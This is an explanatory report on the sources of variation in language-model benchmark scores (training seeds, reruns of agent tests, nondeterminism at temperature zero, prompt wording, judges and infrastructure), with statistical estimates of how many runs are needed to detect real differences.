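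### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. No one appears to have published a measurement of seed noise from repeatedly pretraining a model larger than the 7-billion-weight models of 2024. Recent studies of smaller models mostly find that average scores are stable. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports largely stable performance across seeds in fifty pretraining runs of small models. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a model with 3 billion weights averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% over a set of tasks. Adding a first stage of training on artificial symbol sequences raised these averages by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

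Scores on individual tests vary more than averages. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the same extra stage changed the score by between −0.3 and +0.9 points, so a researcher who did only one run could have concluded that the stage helped or that it hurt. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes repeating the last tenth of a training run three times, each on different text. The average over ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but scores on one test of common sense ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. Scores would probably vary more if the whole run were repeated, since these runs shared their first 90%.

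More measurements exist for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve programming problems, using three seeds for each of three versions of the reward. On LiveCodeBench, a test of recent programming problems, the standard deviation across seeds was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion weights and at most about 0.5 for models with 32 billion. The rates of particular types of failure varied more. With one version of the reward, the share of hard problems on which the larger model wrote programs that were wrong or crashed had a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

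Other reinforcement learning experiments found similar or somewhat larger values:

- *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses three runs to set a margin of 2 points on the success rate at which training levels off, and judges changes to the recipe against it.
- *DAGent* (2026) reports standard deviations below 1.6 points on three tests of research agents, for a model with 8 billion weights and three seeds.
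- *PRIOR* (2026) applied one reinforcement learning recipe to two versions of a model that handles images and text. Over three seeds, the standard deviation was 0.19 points for one version and 1.08 for the other, so even a single recipe has no fixed level of seed noise.

*SD-Search* (2026) used five seeds to compare ways of training a model with 3 billion weights to answer questions using a search engine. Two methods averaged 42.8% and 40.4%, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across seeds. The 2.4-point gap has a standard error of about 0.5 points from seed noise, so five seeds were enough to make it clearly significant by that standard. A third method averaged 42.9%, too close to the first to tell them apart.

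*SD-Search* also suggests that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, generally varies less between seeds than reinforcement learning. But the largest spread in these recent experiments came from supervised fine-tuning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model with about 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. This range was wider than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the recipe. They had already spent weeks building five more training datasets in response to such differences.

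The low score seems to reflect an occasional failure more than ordinary scatter. In that run the model left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, and its score on logic problems fell by about 20 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe for a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points, but they lacked the resources for either.

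Three runs also give only a rough idea of seed noise. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs extends from about half the estimate to six times it. With ten runs, it extends from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. But repeated runs take a lot of computing time. One of the 32-billion-weight runs by Zheng and colleagues took about 44 hours on 256 processors. *SPICE* (2026), a study of pretraining spread across many machines, used one seed per configuration and spent the rest of its computing budget on tuning the settings. It notes that other recent pretraining studies also report single runs because of the cost.

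## The view that test conditions matter most

Testing the same finished model twice can also give two different scores. Many researchers who run tests consider this the most neglected source of variation. Testers often run an agent only once and publish the result without an error bar. Even the usual error bar leaves out the effects of how the test is set up.

### Repeated runs of the same test

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified change when the test is rerun. They combined three open models with two agent programs and two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of a combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4% with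 the agent program R2E-Gym. Given five attempts per task, it solved 53% of the tasks at least once but only 16% all five times.

A 2-point improvement from a single run of one version to a single run of the next may therefore be luck. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a developer needs about nine runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point gain, and 36 runs of each for a 1-point gain.

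The usual formula would have shown that scores could vary this much. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, it gives a standard error of 2.1 points, which is larger than the 1.5-point spread between runs because it also accounts for the choice of tasks. These results are a reason not to publish single scores without error bars, but they don't discredit the formula.

Scores on other tests vary more. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran the same model 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a 95-task test of how well agents use software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Part of the variation comes from the marking, because a language model writes new criteria for every task in every run and then judges the agent against them. The experiment can't separate the variation from marking from variation in the agent's own work.

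If the results of the 95 tasks varied independently, the standard deviation between runs could not exceed about 4.7 points. The excess may be chance, since 23 runs give only a rough estimate, or something may have affected many tasks in the same run. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found signs of such extra variation on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, an agent test. Allowing for it barely changed the ranking of the agents, but it showed that standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

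### Which reasoning gains survived

Rerun noise is especially large on short tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested models whose developers had reported gains in mathematics, with ten runs on each year's 30 AIME questions. They reported a standard deviation between runs of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because 30 independent questions can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. The table shows average scores for some of the models, with each group listed under its starting model.

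| Model | Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Did the gain hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% | |
| Open-RS1 | reinforcement learning | 28.9% | 21.3% | no |
| STILL-3 | reinforcement learning | 34.7% | 24.0% | no |
| FastCuRL | reinforcement learning | 36.3% | 27.0% | mainly on the 2024 questions |
| DeepScaleR | reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 30.3% | yes |
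| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | starting model | 12.3% | 7.3% | |
| OpenThinker | supervised fine-tuning | 30.5% | 26.0% | yes |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. Of the reinforcement learning methods applied to the DeepSeek model, only DeepScaleR's gave robust gains across benchmarks. Reinforcement learning clearly improved models that had only been pretrained, though usually by less than ordinary instruction tuning did. The gains from supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions mostly carried over to the newer questions.

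Repeated runs alone would not have settled every case. STILL-3 gained 6.0 points on the 2024 questions, about 2.6 times the standard error from rerun noise, which looks significant by that measure. But it gained only 1.7 points on the 2025 questions, well within the noise, and more runs on the 2024 questions could not have revealed this.

### Why answers differ at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero does not stop scores from varying between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that they varied at least as much as at the usual settings.

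The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because rounding removes each 4 in turn, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A language model performs a vast number of these additions to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

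Researchers disagree about why the order of the additions changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, point to the many parts of a graphics processor that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) rejects this explanation for ordinary text generation, because a processor that repeats the same multiplication 1,000 times gets the same result each time. It traces the variation to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. When a batch is large, each core of the processor can calculate whole sums on its own. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a tester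 can't control. The type and number of processors can also change the order.

The tiny rounding differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Once the runs pick different tokens, every later token depends on different preceding text. Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests for information about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

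A small change early in a run can determine whether an agent succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which the same model had to add a function to Django, a web programming framework. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one wrote "Let me search" and looked in a single file, while the other wrote "Let me check" and searched a whole directory. The first run put the new code in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

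Small numerical differences are more likely to change a model's answer when the answer is long. Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In the 16-bit arithmetic common for language models, the standard deviation of AIME 2024 scores was 9.2 points for a reasoning model with 7 billion weights and 1.7 points for a model of the same size that doesn't write long chains of reasoning. On the 500 questions of MATH500, it was about 1 point for both models. With 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits, the variation almost disappeared.

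Thinking Machines also wrote software that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a speed test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. Repeatable answers make it easier to find errors in a test, but they don't make the score more accurate, because the choice at each near-tie is still arbitrary, even though it is now the same every time.

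### Prompt wording and marking

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts that contained a few solved examples. This changed the accuracy of the open model LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. Formats that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of this sensitivity to rigid marking, which can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. When a language model judged the answers instead, the average correlation between model rankings under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, a science test. Well-designed marking rules worked about as well as the judge. *JudgeSense* (2026) replies that the judge's sensitivity to prompts also needs measuring.

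An experiment by Messing fits the marking explanation. Under four prompts, average accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions was between 83.9% and 85.3%, and the prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the estimated score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the answers were cut off before the model reached a conclusion. Marking those answers wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

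Typos and rewording can still lower newer models' scores. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions without changing the correct answers. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful type of typo or spacing change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. The most harmful rewording lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. A single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

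These figures are a better measure of how models cope with messy input than of how much two competent testers' results would differ, since a tester would not add typos on purpose. Romanou and colleagues also report that altered prompts account for up to half the variance in performance. That figure is for scores on individual questions, and it includes random variation between reruns because they ran each version only once. Changes on different questions partly cancel out, so the average score varies much less.

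Sensible changes of wording seem to have little effect on current reasoning models' scores on question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI draws this conclusion from experiments such as its gpt-oss runs on GPQA Diamond, but that test is so short that the runs could easily have missed an effect of a few points.

### Software, providers and computing resources

The software and hardware around a model can have larger effects. The table lists measurements from Epoch AI, Hochlehnert and colleagues, and Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026).

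| What the tester changed | Test | Model | Difference in score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent software | SWE-bench Verified | Kimi K2 Thinking | up to 15 points | Epoch AI |
| agent software | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 | up to 11 points | Epoch AI |
| computer cluster | AIME 2024 | an Open-RS model | up to 8 points | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| limits on memory and processing power | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | a Claude model | 6 points | Anthropic |
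| memory | 227 SWE-bench tasks | not specified | 1.5 points | Anthropic |

Some of the 8-point difference between clusters is probably due to chance. If the standard deviation between single runs is about 6 points, then with ten runs on each of five identical clusters, the highest and lowest cluster averages would typically differ by about 4 points.

Agent software has such a large effect because it determines the instructions, the available tools and how results return to the model. The interface used to access the model also affects scores. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a simulated customer service test, through the company's own interface than through a widely used standard one.

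Testers of open models must also choose a provider, because many companies offer access to the same model. Epoch AI compared providers on GPQA Diamond and found that scores differed for every model it tested. Some providers returned empty or shortened answers, and others refused requests that came too quickly. One ran gpt-oss at the same reasoning effort no matter which of three levels the tester requested. Recently released models had more problems than established ones. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it normally avoids in published scores, so the differences are larger than a careful tester would report.

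Anthropic's experiment shows how computing resources can change what a test measures. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic tried six settings, from strict enforcement of these amounts to no limit. Allowing up to three times the recommended amount reduced server failures from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but did not significantly change the score, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while server failures fell by 1.6 points. The agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages.

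Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent tests unless the testers document and match their settings. The settings affected scores in the same direction for several Claude models, but Anthropic had not rigorously tested other developers' models.

The Terminal-Bench (2026) team had already revised 28 tasks in version 2.1, some because of unsuitable resource limits. For version 4.0, it used Anthropic's method to choose limits that don't affect the scores, gave agents eight hours for every task, repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Version numbers now show which old results are still usable. If the first number changes, testers must run the agents again. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the old attempts. If only the third changes, the old scores still stand.

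### Why more questions don't remove the error

Messing's argument about prompts and judges follows from how each source of error averages out. In a simplified form that leaves out interactions between the sources,

squared standard error = Q/n + P/a + J/b,

where Q, P and J are the variances from questions, prompts and judges, and n, a and b are the numbers of each. Adding questions shrinks only the first term.

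Judging from Messing's four MMLU prompts, the choice of prompt typically moves a score by about 0.7 points. For a model scoring 85%, this would raise the standard error only from 2.5 to 2.6 points on 200 questions, but from 0.3 to about 0.8 points on all 14,042.

Judges can add much more variation. Messing had three judge models, each with five prompts, mark 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With one judge, one prompt and 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% interval contained the average over all 15 combinations only 78% of the time. On a small sample from AILuminate, a safety test, differences connected with the judges accounted for 73% of the variance of the average score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. The argument that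 test conditions matter most is therefore much stronger for tests that rely on a judge than for tests with an answer key.

### Comparing models under a common set-up

Most readers want to know the gap between two models' scores, and anything that raises or lowers both scores equally leaves that gap unchanged. Epoch AI therefore considers one standard agent program usually sufficient for comparing models, and warns that customising the software for each model risks tuning it to the test. A common set-up removes every effect that the models share, but it doesn't help readers compare scores from different developers who each use their own set-up.

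Using a common set-up also fails when the set-up suits one model better than another. With a minimal agent program written by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4%. With R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it, the scores were 34.9% and 34.4%. Devstral-2's lead was therefore 32 points with the first set-up but only half a point with the second.

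Identical settings can also be unfair. With the minimal program, reducing the temperature to zero lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points but did not significantly change Devstral-2's. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the best temperature for each model instead of one for all. On one Terminal-Bench task, a tight memory limit favours models that write the necessary mathematics themselves over models that start by installing a large set of statistics packages, which exceeds the limit.

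Messing estimated the size of this problem from 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models with six agent programs. After removing the effects common to all models, Messing found that a model's score still varied between programs by a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published intervals accounted only for variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. They did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When Messing included the variation between agent programs, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

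For two models tested with one agent program, a standard deviation of 3.5 points adds about 4.9 points to the standard error of the gap. Even with unlimited tasks, a tester would need a gap of about 10 points to expect it to hold with other agent programs. A buyer who will use the same program as the tester doesn't need this allowance. For a more general claim, averaging over six programs would reduce the required gap to about 4 points, at six times the cost of testing with one.
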